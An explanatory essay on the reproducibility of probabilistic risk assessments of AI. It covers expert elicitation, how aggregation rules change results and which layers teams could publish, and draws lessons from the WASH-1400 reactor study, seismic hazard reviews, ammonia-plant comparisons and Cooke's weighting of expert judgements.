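# Reproducibility and data transparency in probabilistic risk assessments of AI

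## What a probabilistic risk assessment contains and what it takes to check one

A probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) breaks a possible harm into steps, gives each step a probability or a quantity, and combines them into an estimate of risk. Engineers developed the method for nuclear power and aerospace, where they knew a system's components and could largely predict how each might fail. More recently, researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence to estimate, for example, how much extra damage criminals could do in a year by using a large language model (LLM), the type of AI system behind chatbots, or how likely people are to lose control of a highly capable system.

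Unlike a reactor study, an assessment of AI-assisted attacks can't draw on decades of records, so analysts ask experts for most of the numbers and combine the answers by computer. The result may be a single figure, such as a 5% chance of more than $1 billion in damage. To check that figure, a reader needs to know what the experts were asked, what each of them answered, and how the analysts used the answers.

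Such doubt is reasonable even in industries with long experience of the method. Rae, Alexander and McDermid (2014), in *Fixing the cracks in the crystal ball*, argued that there is not enough evidence that quantitative risk assessment in general is fit for purpose. Its defenders distinguish poor assessments from properly conducted ones, but Rae and colleagues argued that this helps only if people have a robust way to find the flaws in a particular assessment.

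### From scenario to headline number

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from Kaplan and Garrick's older definition of risk as a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. The scenario is an ordered chain of events that leads from a hazard to harm. A hazard is a source of harm, such as a model's ability to write malicious code. Analysts can work forwards from an initiating event to build an event tree, or backwards from the harm through the combinations of causes behind it to build a fault tree. When several variables influence one another, they may draw a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables pointing to it.

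Assessors then assign numbers to the chain. For a cyberattack, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) uses four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt gets through every step, and the damage from a success. In an invented example, 20 groups each make five attempts a year, 2% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $3 million. Expected damage is then 20 × 5 × 0.02 × $3 million, or $6 million a year. If the attempts are independent, the same inputs also give an 87% probability of at least one success in the year (1 − 0.98^100). An assessment could use either figure as its headline number, although the two sound very different.

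Analysts usually run the calculation once for attackers without AI and again for attackers with it. The uplift is the increase in a risk factor between the two runs. If AI raises the success rate in the example from 2% to 3%, the uplift in that factor is one percentage point, and expected damage rises to $9 million.

When data are lacking, the numbers come from expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities or quantities from experts. It is often a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and may revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's. In the variant that Murray and colleagues follow, each expert answers alone, the group discusses the answers, each expert answers again, and the organisers combine the second set without requiring the experts to agree. For each quantity, experts give a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best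 guess, and then their confidence, between 50% and 100%, that the true value lies within the range. This order is meant to reduce overconfidence.

Raw estimates are an expert's own answers before any averaging, fitting or exclusion. A rationale is the written reason for an estimate. Few people understand both AI and, say, ransomware, so some teams also use an LLM panel, in which several instances of a large language model, usually given different expert roles, answer the questions in place of people.

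The questions put to experts can be strange. Murray and colleagues ask experts to imagine a language model for which one particular task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, is the hardest it can solve more than nine times out of ten. The expert must infer from that one task what else the model could do, and then judge how often a certain kind of criminal group would succeed at a certain step with its help. A table that lists only 0.4 for that step doesn't show what the expert had to imagine and infer to reach that number.

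Checking an assessment also requires knowing what the experts assumed when they estimated each step. The probability that steps A and B both happen is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B given that A has happened. Multiplying the experts' estimates is correct if they judged B assuming A had happened. If they judged B on its own, multiplying is correct only when the steps are independent. For example, if two steps each have a probability of 0.5, the probability that both happen is 0.25 if they are independent, but 0.5 if a common cause makes them always succeed or fail together.

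Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, observe that most current models assume their parameters are independent, and that modellers rarely explain why. Yet an AI system that is good at creating malware is probably also good at evading detection. Modelling such links takes much more work as parameters are added, since five parameters form ten pairs and ten parameters form forty-five. Murray and colleagues make the probability of each step conditional on the success of earlier steps, but acknowledge that they leave out the link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although a higher chance should attract more attackers.

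An expert who answers 20%, 50% and 90% gives three points, and the analysts must then choose a curve that fits them. Murray and colleagues use beta distributions for probabilities, because these stay between 0 and 1, and the related PERT distribution for quantities such as dollars. The mean of a PERT distribution is (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the minimum, b is the maximum and m is the most likely value. A PERT distribution that runs from $1 million to $15 million and peaks at $2 million has a mean of $4 million, twice the most likely value.

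A Monte Carlo simulation repeatedly draws random values from the input distributions to obtain the distribution of the result. Ten thousand draws give ten thousand values for annual damage, and the headline number is their mean, their median, or the share above a threshold. The simulation carries the experts' uncertainty through to the result but adds no information about the inputs, so more draws cannot correct poor input distributions.

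### Why published averages cannot settle the result

The aggregation rule is the formula that combines several experts' estimates into one number or distribution. The choice of rule can change the result by a factor of two or more. For example, a harm might require two steps, with three experts each giving a probability for step A and a probability for step B given that A has happened.

| | Step A | Step B | A × B | Step B, reversed | A × B, reversed |
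|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Expert 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Expert 3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.5 | 0.36 |

An analyst who averages the experts' answers for each step first gets 0.5 and 0.5, which multiply to 0.25. An analyst who first multiplies each expert's two answers and then averages the three products gets about 0.14. If the experts instead answer step B with 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, the step averages and their product stay the same, but the average of the experts' products rises to about 0.36.

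The mean of the products equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which measures whether the experts who give high probabilities for A also give high ones for B. In this example, the covariance is about −0.107 with the original answers and +0.107 with the reversed ones. An outsider can't calculate it from the step averages or from a chart of the spread of answers at each step, because both versions contain one 0.9, one 0.5 and one 0.1 at each step. The outsider needs a table that links each expert's answers across the steps, under a pseudonym if necessary.

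Longer chains widen the gap. If one expert answers 0.9 at every step of a five-step chain, another 0.5 and a third 0.1, multiplying the step averages gives 0.03, while averaging the experts' products gives 0.21. The result also depends on the formula used to combine the answers. In the two-step case, the median of the experts' products is 0.09 with the original answers and 0.25 with the reversed ones. The geometric mean (the cube root of the three values multiplied together) gives about 0.13 for both sets of answers, whether it is taken before or after multiplying the steps.

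Specialists disagree about whether to multiply the factors or average across experts first. The simulation by Murray and colleagues draws all factors from one expert at a time, with each expert equally likely to be chosen, which amounts to multiplying each expert's factors first. A good argument for this order is that somebody who gives each of three experts a one-in-three chance of being right should average their overall conclusions, and should not pair one expert's view of A with another's incompatible view of B.

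Baker and Olaleye (2013), in *Combining Experts*, recommend the opposite. They found that combining the experts' estimates at each step, before multiplying, led to smaller errors with less variance. The difference could be quite small on average in their simulation, but with actual data it could be significant for an individual decision. Olaleye (2013), in *Effects of Different Methods of Aggregation of Probabilities*, calls the error from combining after multiplying systematic.

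Such an error can arise when each expert's answer is the truth plus a personal error, and experts who are too high on A tend to be too high on B as well. Multiplying each expert's answers before averaging then carries the full covariance of those errors into the result, while averaging the n experts' answers to each question before multiplying cuts it to one nth. The covariance is informative if the experts hold rival but coherent pictures of the world, but it is noise if some are simply gloomier than others. If each expert's answers are linked, an outsider can at least calculate the result both ways and see whether the choice matters.

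### The layers that a team could publish

An assessment has ten layers, and a team can release any of them without the others.

1. Model structure: the steps, the connections between them, the independence assumptions and the period that the estimate covers.
2. Exact question wording, with units, definitions and conditions such as "given that the previous step succeeded".
3. Evidence shown to the experts, for instance incident reports, past frequencies and descriptions of benchmark tasks. Two panels may differ only because they read different briefings.
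4. Raw estimates by round, linked by expert. The final round alone would hide how far the discussion moved people, and in which direction.
5. Rationales. These can expose a pair of experts who gave the same number for contradictory reasons, or who understood the question differently.
6. Exclusions: whose answers the organisers dropped, on what grounds, and what the result would have been with them.
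7. The aggregation rule at every stage. Murray and colleagues, for example, show the panel a median between rounds but sample the experts with equal weight in the final simulation.
8. Fitted distributions, including the family of curves and its parameters. The curves of Murray and colleagues describe uncertainty about an average and leave out the spread of individual outcomes, so by their own account they probably underestimate total risk where a few extreme cases dominate the damage.
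9. Code, with the versions of all software and the random seeds. A seed is the starting value that fixes a computer's sequence of random numbers. Without it, a simulation of 10,000 draws will typically put a true 1% anywhere between about 0.8% and 1.2%.
10. Outputs, preferably as whole distributions.

Touzet and colleagues reproduce Paté-Cornell's scale for the treatment of uncertainty, which runs from level 0, where analysts only identify a hazard, to level 5. At level 4, analysts present a single curve showing the probability that damage will reach or exceed each amount. That curve mixes natural variation with lack of knowledge. At level 5, they present a family of curves, and the distance between them shows how far the experts, or other sources, disagree. A team that publishes only one curve, or one point on it, omits that information.

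Some layers of an assessment could also help an attacker. This is the main reason people have proposed tiered disclosure, in which the public, vetted researchers and regulators would each see a different level of detail.

### Four ways to check an estimate

"Reproducible" can refer to different things, and the layers that are enough for one are often useless for another. A rerun means running the authors' code on their data to see whether the published result comes out. Re-analysis means applying different methods or assumptions to the same data, such as using a median in place of a mean. Re-elicitation means putting the same questions to a new panel. Validation means comparing the estimates with what happened, or with measurable quantities.

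| Check | Layers it needs | What can still be wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun | Raw estimates, exclusions, code with versions and seeds, outputs | Anything in the code, the data or the model that was wrong the first time |
| Re-analysis | Model structure, question wording, linked raw estimates, exclusions, aggregation rule, fitted distributions, outputs | A mistaken panel, or a pathway that nobody asked about |
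| Re-elicitation | Model structure, question wording, evidence shown, raw estimates by round, rationales, exclusions, aggregation rule | A badly framed question, or a belief that both panels share |
| Validation | Question wording, dated estimates or outputs, and a measured outcome from outside the assessment | A poor model that was lucky, if outcomes are few |

If only some of the materials are released, only some of the steps can be checked. For example, someone who has the fitted distributions and the code but not the raw estimates can rerun the simulation, but has to trust that the distributions were fitted and the experts' estimates combined correctly. A competent outsider can do a re-analysis without the original code by writing new code from a full description. This is sometimes a better test, because the new code will not contain the same typing errors.

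An exact rerun is the easiest of the four to define and the weakest as evidence that an estimate is right. If a programmer typed 0.2 where an expert said 0.02, everyone who runs the file will get the same tenfold error. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a similar mistake, in which Lockheed Martin software used imperial units where NASA's software required metric ones. Rerunning the Lockheed Martin code would have produced the same imperial numbers.

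Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, who discuss that case, give the general argument. A risk calculation yields the probability of a catastrophe on the condition that the argument behind it is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and S for a sound argument. What people want to know is

P(X) = P(X | S) × P(S) + P(X | not S) × P(not S),

and the analysts have calculated only the first factor, P(X | S). Suppose they arrive at one in a billion. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed the catastrophe still has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening. The total comes to just over one in a million, a thousand times the calculated figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

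Ord and colleagues split soundness into three parts: an adequate background theory, an adequate model derived from it, and correct calculations. In a PRA of AI, the theory might be the assumption that benchmark scores track what criminals can do, while the model is the particular chain of steps. Rerunning the calculations doesn't test the theory or the model, and it only partly tests whether the calculations are correct, because a wrong calculation can give the same result every time.

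It is hard to say how often arguments fail. One study estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones, though retraction catches only conspicuous flaws. Another found errors in roughly 11% of a sample of statistical results from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and transcription. These rates come from other kinds of work, so they can only suggest an order of magnitude for risk models.

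The thousandfold correction does not apply to every AI estimate. Ord and colleagues restrict their argument to very small probabilities, where almost any alternative value is higher, and accept that elsewhere a flaw could just as well mean that the true risk is lower. Many published AI estimates are in the range of whole percentages. Suppose a model gives 10%, and a reader thinks there is a 30% chance that its structure is inadequate. If the reader would estimate the risk at 2% in that case, their overall estimate might be 7.6%; if they would estimate it at 40%, it might be 19%. The simulation's output does not help the reader choose between 2% and 40%. Choosing requires examining the model's steps, wording and rationales, which someone can rerun the simulation without checking.

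### The shortage of outcomes

Most models can eventually be checked against outcomes, even if they are poorly documented. Anyone can compare a weather service's forecasts with the next day's weather, even if its code is secret, and insurers can compare a flood model with flood records. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI risk models can't be checked this way, because the catastrophes they describe have not occurred and the near misses that might stand in for them are poorly documented. Waiting for the catastrophes would defeat the purpose of assessing the risk. A mistake in an AI risk estimate can therefore survive indefinitely unless somebody finds it in the inputs, and outsiders can examine only the inputs that the team has released.

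Years without a catastrophe add little evidence about how likely one is. If the true annual risk is 1%, the probability of ten years without a catastrophe is 90%. If the annual risk is 5%, that probability is still 60%. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.5, and the annual risk is unlikely to stay constant for that long because AI systems change so much. An absence of events can still rule out very high estimates. Murray and colleagues note that the lack of biological attacks in recent years sets an upper bound on the risk of such attacks.

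Analysts can validate parts of a model instead. An uplift study measures how much better people perform a task with AI than without it. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the study's results with the experts' estimate for the corresponding step before entering the results into the model. Murray and colleagues want to register predictions of such results in advance, so that nobody can adjust the estimate afterwards. For frequent harms, analysts can also use a cruder test and compare the model's predictions with yearly totals. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage from cybercrime and the totals do not change, some part of the model needs revision.

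Even cybercrime, which has far more incidents than any other area of AI risk, is a poor benchmark for checking risk estimates. Sources differ widely on the damage from attacks, and incident databases often omit whether the attacker used AI. Jackson and colleagues also expect baseline data on attacks without AI to become steadily harder to find as criminals adopt language models for routine work. Murray and colleagues add that AI capabilities and attack statistics are changing at the same time, which makes it difficult to attribute a change in the statistics to a particular level of capability.

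Some tests don't require data on outcomes. In a sensitivity analysis, analysts vary one input and measure how much the result changes. If it changes little, an error in that input matters less. They can also check whether the same inputs remain the most important when a different panel supplies the numbers. Outsiders can use both tests to decide which inputs to examine first, but a model that passes them can still misrepresent the world. Two independent methods can also agree and both be wrong, as Murray and colleagues concede about their own comparisons.

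## Nuclear and chemical plants: how risk studies came to document their judgements

In 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission began a study of how likely a serious accident was at the country's nuclear power plants. Congress had to decide whether to extend the Price-Anderson Act, which limits operators' liability for such accidents. A 1957 report had estimated only how bad a large accident could be, because experts did not yet think its probability could be estimated. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* recounts that one official, Hanauer, wondered whether the agency dared to start the study before it knew how to do it.

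The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), usually called WASH-1400 after its report number, was the first PRA of commercial nuclear power. Within four years, the commission had withdrawn its support for the study's summary and main risk estimate.

### What WASH-1400 estimated

The engineer Norman Rasmussen led the study, which estimated the probability that a reactor core would melt and the deaths and damage that would follow. His team couldn't count past cases because no core had yet melted in a commercial light-water reactor, the type they were studying. Instead, they drew event trees and fault trees for two plants, estimated how often pumps, valves and operators would fail, and combined the numbers. They estimated that a single reactor would have about one core melt in 20,000 years of operation, with an uncertainty of a factor of five, giving a range from one in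 100,000 years to one in 4,000.

There was too little operating experience to confirm such a figure. By 1978 the largest US reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years, and at the estimated rate the expected number of core melts in that time was 0.015.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over regulation from the older agency in January 1975, presented the results confidently. In its press release, it said that a person living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of being killed by a reactor accident, and that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities.

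Some of the doubts came from inside the government. The Atomic Energy Commission's regulatory staff had asked the team, in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study* (1974), to explain and justify its methods and numbers better. After the study came out, Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC about his misgivings, especially about the Executive Summary. In 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis, some of whom had criticized the study and some of whom had defended it. They reported a year later in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978).

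### What the reviewers could and could not follow

Lewis and his colleagues called WASH-1400 "inscrutable". It was nearly a foot thick, had no index, and did not number its pages consecutively. About thirty pages on common-cause failures, in which one event such as a fire disables several systems at once, appeared twice, word for word, and another appendix referred readers to both copies with no warning that they were identical. Each of the seven reviewers had tried to trace how the study team treated some subject, and had followed it from the main report through successive appendices without finding the final answer. As far as they knew, every other reviewer had the same difficulty. The study team also did not clearly label which numbers were measurements, which came from models, and which were somebody's judgement.

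The reviewers could find mistakes in the calculations that the team had written out. In the best-known example, the team needed the probability that three adjacent control rods, which shut a reactor down, would all fail to insert. If each rod fails independently with a probability of one in 10,000, the answer is 10^-12. If one rod failure in a hundred makes the others fail too, the answer is 10^-6. The team treated these as lower and upper bounds and took the square root of their product, 10^-9.

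An ordinary average of the same two numbers is 5 × 10^-7, which is 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues considered the lower bound absurd and saw no reason to think the true value lay midway between the two on a logarithmic scale. They preferred an estimate from experience, which was one failure in 659 reactor-years, when a shutdown system failed a test at a US-designed reactor in Germany. With monthly tests, such a fault would last about two weeks, so the chance that the system has failed when it is needed is 1/659 × 2/52, or about 6 in 100,000. That was four to five times the estimate in WASH-1400.

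They used the study's own figures to catch another error. In reply to critics of the draft, the team had written that radioactive strontium seeping into a fairly small river would stay well below the permitted concentration. Elsewhere, the study put the release at more than 100 curies a day. A river with the stated flow of 13,000 cubic feet per second carries about 32 billion litres a day, so each litre would contain about 3 billionths of a curie, ten times the limit then in force.

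The square-root method drew more anger than anything else in the study, though many other parts mattered at least as much to the conclusions. Lewis and colleagues attributed the anger to the method's clarity, which let critics prove it wrong, whereas arguments over the more subjective inputs tended to end with each side calling the other mistaken. A team that writes down its formulas will therefore attract more criticism of them than a team that leaves them vague, so the number of errors outsiders find is a poor guide to which of two studies is better.

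The reviewers did little to check some other parts of WASH-1400. Many of the accident sequences depended on human error, but none of the seven reviewers specialized in it. They consulted several specialists, who thought the human-error estimates were well done, but nobody had carried out a substantive review. The reviewers also didn't verify the team's claim that the many accident sequences it had discarded added up to very little, though they saw no reason to doubt it.

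### Too high, too low, or only too certain

Lewis and colleagues could not say whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low. The team had given operators no credit for improvising in an emergency, which pushed the estimate up, but had probably understated common-cause failures, which pushed it down. The reviewers were sure, however, that the stated uncertainty, a factor of five, was too small. It did not account for the thin data, the arbitrary models, or the extrapolation from two reactors to a hundred. For example, the boiling-water plant that the team analysed had an automatic pump trip that cut the calculated probability of one kind of core melt by a factor of ten, but many other reactors had no such device in 1975.

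They did not offer a better factor. They also thought some common complaints were unimportant. For example, they thought the team's decision to fit a log-normal curve to almost everything, including data that did not look log-normal, was unlikely to change an estimate by more than a factor of two or three.

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the electricity industry's research body, also reviewed the study. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* reports general agreement between the two reviews but gives a firmer conclusion, that WASH-1400 was at most too optimistic by a factor of less than four, and was more likely pessimistic. Two competent groups reviewing the same document therefore disagreed about whether anyone could know the direction of its error. When asked on television, in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, whether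 Rasmussen's findings might be right although nobody could measure whether they were, Lewis said that this was exactly so.

### What the regulator withdrew in 1979

On 18 January 1979 the NRC issued a policy statement, which its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress. The NRC withdrew any past endorsement of the study's Executive Summary, agreed that the study's original peer review had been inadequate, and said it did not regard the numerical estimate of overall risk as reliable. It told its staff to send the later review to everyone known to have received the study, and to attach the review and the statement to any future copies. Staff also had to find out how far earlier licensing decisions had relied on the numbers.

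The NRC kept the method and still let staff use it to compare accident sequences or alternative designs, as long as they took the criticisms into account. Such comparisons are more reliable because an error common to both sides partly cancels out. The accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, ten weeks after the policy statement, gave some support to using the method this way. WASH-1400 had identified human error, small losses of coolant and transients (disturbances in a plant's normal operation) as important contributors to risk, and Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's priorities did not reflect this. In the accident, a valve stuck open, the operators misread what was happening, and part of the core melted.

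The NRC returned to the overall question with NUREG-1150, a study of five plants completed in 1990. Critics of a 1987 draft had objected to its method of collecting expert judgements. For the final version, the NRC recruited panels of outside experts, trained them to express uncertainty as probabilities, and gave them time to prepare their own analyses. The study's analysts averaged the experts' distributions with equal weights rather than weighting experts by their accuracy on questions with known answers. They published the individual distributions and the reasoning behind them in supporting volumes, so readers could see who disagreed with the average and why.

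### Two earthquake studies of the same sites

Rasmussen's team concluded that earthquakes added little to the risk of a core melt. Lewis and colleagues were not convinced, because Rasmussen's team had assumed that an earthquake must disable at least two safety systems to cause a melt, but had forgotten to count how many such pairs a plant contains. The team had also used the square-root method again. Hsieh and Okrent made different assumptions and found that earthquakes might add substantially to the risk.

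Seismic hazard is hardest to estimate in the eastern United States, where large earthquakes are rare and the historical record is short. Analysts estimate how often shaking at a site will exceed a given strength by combining a model of where and how often earthquakes occur with a model of how the shaking weakens over distance. They relied heavily on experts for both models. *Seismic Hazard Characterization of the Eastern United States* (Bernreuter, Savy et al., 1984) presented the first results, for ten sites, of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's work for the NRC. EPRI ran a parallel study for the utilities with six teams of earth scientists. Later in the 1980s both groups published estimates for most nuclear sites in the region. Livermore's mean hazard was often far higher than EPRI's for the same site, although the medians were much closer.

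When two studies' means differ but their medians don't, that suggests a few very high estimates are responsible. Suppose four experts put the annual chance of damaging shaking at 1 in 100,000 and a fifth puts it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is about 1 in 4,800, and the fifth expert's estimate accounts for 96% of it. Livermore had used five experts on ground motion and reported results by expert, so outsiders could see that one of them, known as ground-motion expert 5, had chosen a model that predicted much stronger shaking than the others' models and raised the mean at many sites. If Livermore had released only its combined curves, outsiders could have seen the gap with EPRI but not traced it to one expert's choice.

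Livermore's own comparison of the studies found further causes. Its analysts had counted earthquakes down to magnitude 3.75, while EPRI's had started at 5 because they considered smaller ones unlikely to damage engineered structures. Livermore had also adjusted for the soil at each site. The two groups had therefore calculated somewhat different things, and neither difference shows that anyone judged the geology badly. Livermore later asked its experts new questions and gave them more feedback, and the estimates that the NRC published in 1994 were considerably lower and closer to EPRI's.

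The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI then paid for a committee to settle how such studies should use experts. Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis group, chaired this Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC). Its most important conclusion, in *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), was that differences between studies came from procedure rather than technical matters. This slightly overstates the case, because the choice of a minimum magnitude is technical. But a common procedure would have made both groups state and defend that choice before they published.

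### What SSHAC and NUREG-1563 require a team to record

The committee applied its advice to itself. Its second volume includes the experts' results from before, during and after a workshop on ground motion, so a reader can see how the discussion changed them. The current edition of the guidance is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies*, from 2018. Its authors leave earlier studies and guidance valid but want all new studies to follow the 2018 text. The two editions divide the documentation differently:

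| Item | 1997 guidelines | 2018 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Process | How the team carried out each element of the study | The process used, including the evaluation of data and models |
| Evidence | Data behind the earthquake-source and ground-motion models | All data considered, with a project database |
| Models | Methods and models for sources, for ground motion and for the final calculation | Each element of the models, with a separate document that gives the hazard analyst the exact inputs |
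| Results | Hazard curves, broken down by earthquake source, magnitude and distance | Hazard results, with instructions for their use |
| Tests | Sensitivity analyses and comparisons with other studies | Sensitivity analyses, run before the final calculation so that the team can respond to them |
| Data files | Computer-readable files, as a second tier of documentation | Covered by the database and the input document |
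| Review | A structured peer review | Review of the report itself, and a record of the peer reviewers' comments |

The guidelines define four levels of study, of increasing cost and complexity. At Level 4, a facilitator collects judgements from a panel of experts and combines them. At Level 3, a smaller team questions outside experts and then builds a single model meant to represent the full range of technically defensible views. The 1997 guidelines deal mostly with Level 4, but analysts have since favoured Level 3. *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities* describes a Level 3 study that built a regional source model between April 2008 and December 2011.

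The shift changes what an outsider can check. A Level 3 report gives the team's reasons for each alternative's weight, and a reader who disagrees can change a weight and recalculate. But the weights belong to the team as a whole, so a reader has no individual answers to compare and could not find another "expert 5".

NRC staff kept closer to individual answers in NUREG-1563 (1996), their guidance on expert elicitation for the disposal of high-level radioactive waste. It has nine steps, and a reviewer should be able to follow each of them from the record:

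1. Objectives: what the elicitation is for and how the analysts will use the answers.
2. Selection of experts: the grounds for choosing them. Experts must be willing to let the organisers publish their names beside their judgements, and to declare possible conflicts of interest.
3. Breakdown of the problem: the precise questions, with their assumptions.
4. Background information: the data that the organisers gave to every expert.
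5. Training: how the experts practised giving probabilities and learned about common biases.
6. Elicitation: each expert's judgements and the reasons for them.
7. Feedback: any revision an expert made afterwards, and why.
8. Aggregation: how the analysts combined the answers, and how they treated views far from the rest.
9. Documentation: a record of what the organisers did, why they did it, and who took part.

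Steps 3, 4, 6, 7 and 8 cover most of what a re-analysis or a re-elicitation needs. Neither document guarantees public access to working code, and an input file is of limited use to anyone who can't run the program that reads it.

### One ammonia store, many risk analyses

For chemical plants, European researchers deliberately arranged the kind of comparison that Livermore and EPRI had produced unintentionally. Between 1988 and 1990, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked eleven teams from companies, public authorities and research institutes to analyse the same ammonia storage plant. The teams first worked independently, and their risk estimates differed by several powers of ten. The organisers then set them narrower tasks with common assumptions to find out where the differences arose.

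A decade later the centre repeated the exercise with Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, as ASSURANCE. Seven experienced teams analysed another ammonia store. For some accidents, such as the failure of a particular pipe or loading arm, their frequency estimates again differed by several powers of ten, even though all seven had the same drawings and had visited the same site. Teams that ranked accidents by probability and teams that looked mainly at the worst consequences could also rank different accidents highest, though the teams broadly agreed on which ones were serious.

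Much of the variation in the results came from how the teams defined the accident. Two analysts can both write "pipe rupture" while one assumes that an operator closes a valve within minutes and the other assumes a much longer leak. The teams also took failure rates from different databases and used different models for the gas release and its spread downwind. The coordinators could separate these causes because the teams handed over their scenarios and intermediate results as well as their final risk figures.

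The two exercises show that one team's uncertainty range can leave out the largest source of uncertainty, the choice of team. Neither exercise shows which team was right, and seven or eleven teams are too few to estimate the spread between teams' results precisely.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

SaferAI, an organisation that models AI-assisted cyberattacks, cites WASH-1400 as a precedent for putting numbers on a new technology before much experience exists. The comparison is partly fair because Rasmussen's team also had to fill gaps with judgement. But they had failure records for many of the parts, since valves and pumps fail often enough for the failures to be counted. Where nuclear data were thin, the team could borrow from other industries, which Lewis and colleagues thought was the best course available. An AI study has no comparable stock of parts with known failure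 rates.

Nuclear data are weaker where people are involved. The Union of Concerned Scientists has argued that plant risk studies assume that workers make far fewer mistakes than operating experience shows. Human behaviour is the part of a reactor study that most resembles an AI study, where the important quantities include how many criminals will try an attack and how competently they will use a model.

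Lewis and colleagues accepted expert judgement when it rested on experience. Their example was horse racing, where starting odds agree remarkably well with long-run results because handicappers and bettors have seen so many races. They also noted that people in Rasmussen's project had judged single steps of a kind they knew, rather than guessing the overall probability of a core melt. They considered judgement dangerous where no experience existed, as with the rupture of a reactor's pressure vessel. In those cases, they wanted analysts to identify the judgement clearly and treat any result that depended on it with extra caution. Many steps in an AI risk model also lack such experience, so modellers have more reason than Rasmussen's team to mark which inputs are judgements.

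The other difference is the regulator. US rules require a plant's owner to address uncertainty about earthquakes with a suitable analysis, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission presents the 1997 guidelines as a response to that requirement. The Commission could also appoint reviewers, pay for a second elicitation, and forbid its staff to rely on a number. An AI team that publishes a risk estimate usually has no regulator with such powers, and any documentation beyond what the law requires is voluntary.

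Reviewers were hard to find even with a regulator. WASH-1400 took three years and millions of dollars, and few organisations could afford to examine it properly. Many of the people competent to do so worked in the reactor industry, and Lewis and colleagues suspected that they felt some inhibitions about criticizing it. AI has a similar problem, as many of its specialists work for the developers. There is also less time to study an AI model. The regional earthquake model took nearly four years, which is reasonable for geology but longer than most AI models stay in use.

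## Cooke's open database of expert judgements

Reactor and earthquake studies of the 1980s showed how far experts disagreed, but not whose estimates tended to be accurate. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method that measures each expert's accuracy and gives more weight to the more accurate ones. He and his colleagues also released the raw estimates from dozens of studies that used it. Other researchers have re-analysed these estimates to test whether the method works, and some have concluded that it offers no clear advantage over a simple average of the experts' estimates.

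### Seed questions, scores and weights

In Cooke's method, which he calls the classical model, experts answer the study's questions and also a set of seed questions. The seed questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers or will learn them later, but the experts don't know them. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives an example from a US study of food-borne illness, in which experts were asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in 2016 were positive for Salmonella. The answer was 200.

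Experts usually give three numbers for each question: a low value that they think the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These divide the possible answers into four intervals with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. For N seed questions, let p_k be the probability of interval k and s_k the share of true answers that fell in it. The analyst calculates

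T = 2N × Σ s_k ln(s_k / p_k).

If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, T approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The calibration score is the probability, under this distribution, of a T at least as large as the one observed. A score near zero means the expert's probabilities fit the true answers badly.

The information score rewards narrow ranges. For each seed question, the analyst takes the smallest range that contains all the experts' answers and the true one, and usually adds 10% at each end. If r_k is the share of that range covered by interval k, the expert's information on that question is

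Σ p_k ln(p_k / r_k),

and the score is the average over all the seed questions. An expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, or is zero if calibration is below a cut-off. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined distribution the best score on the seed questions.

Suppose two members of a panel answer ten seed questions, and the range for each question runs from 0 to 100:

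| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to every question (5%, median, 95%) | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| True answers in each interval | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| Information | 0.23 | 1.15 |
| Product | 0.19 | 0.0021 |

Expert B is five times as informative as Expert A, but six of the ten true answers fell outside B's 90% ranges. Expert A therefore gets about 90 times B's weight. Calibration usually determines which experts get more weight in real panels too, because calibration scores differ by much larger factors than information scores.

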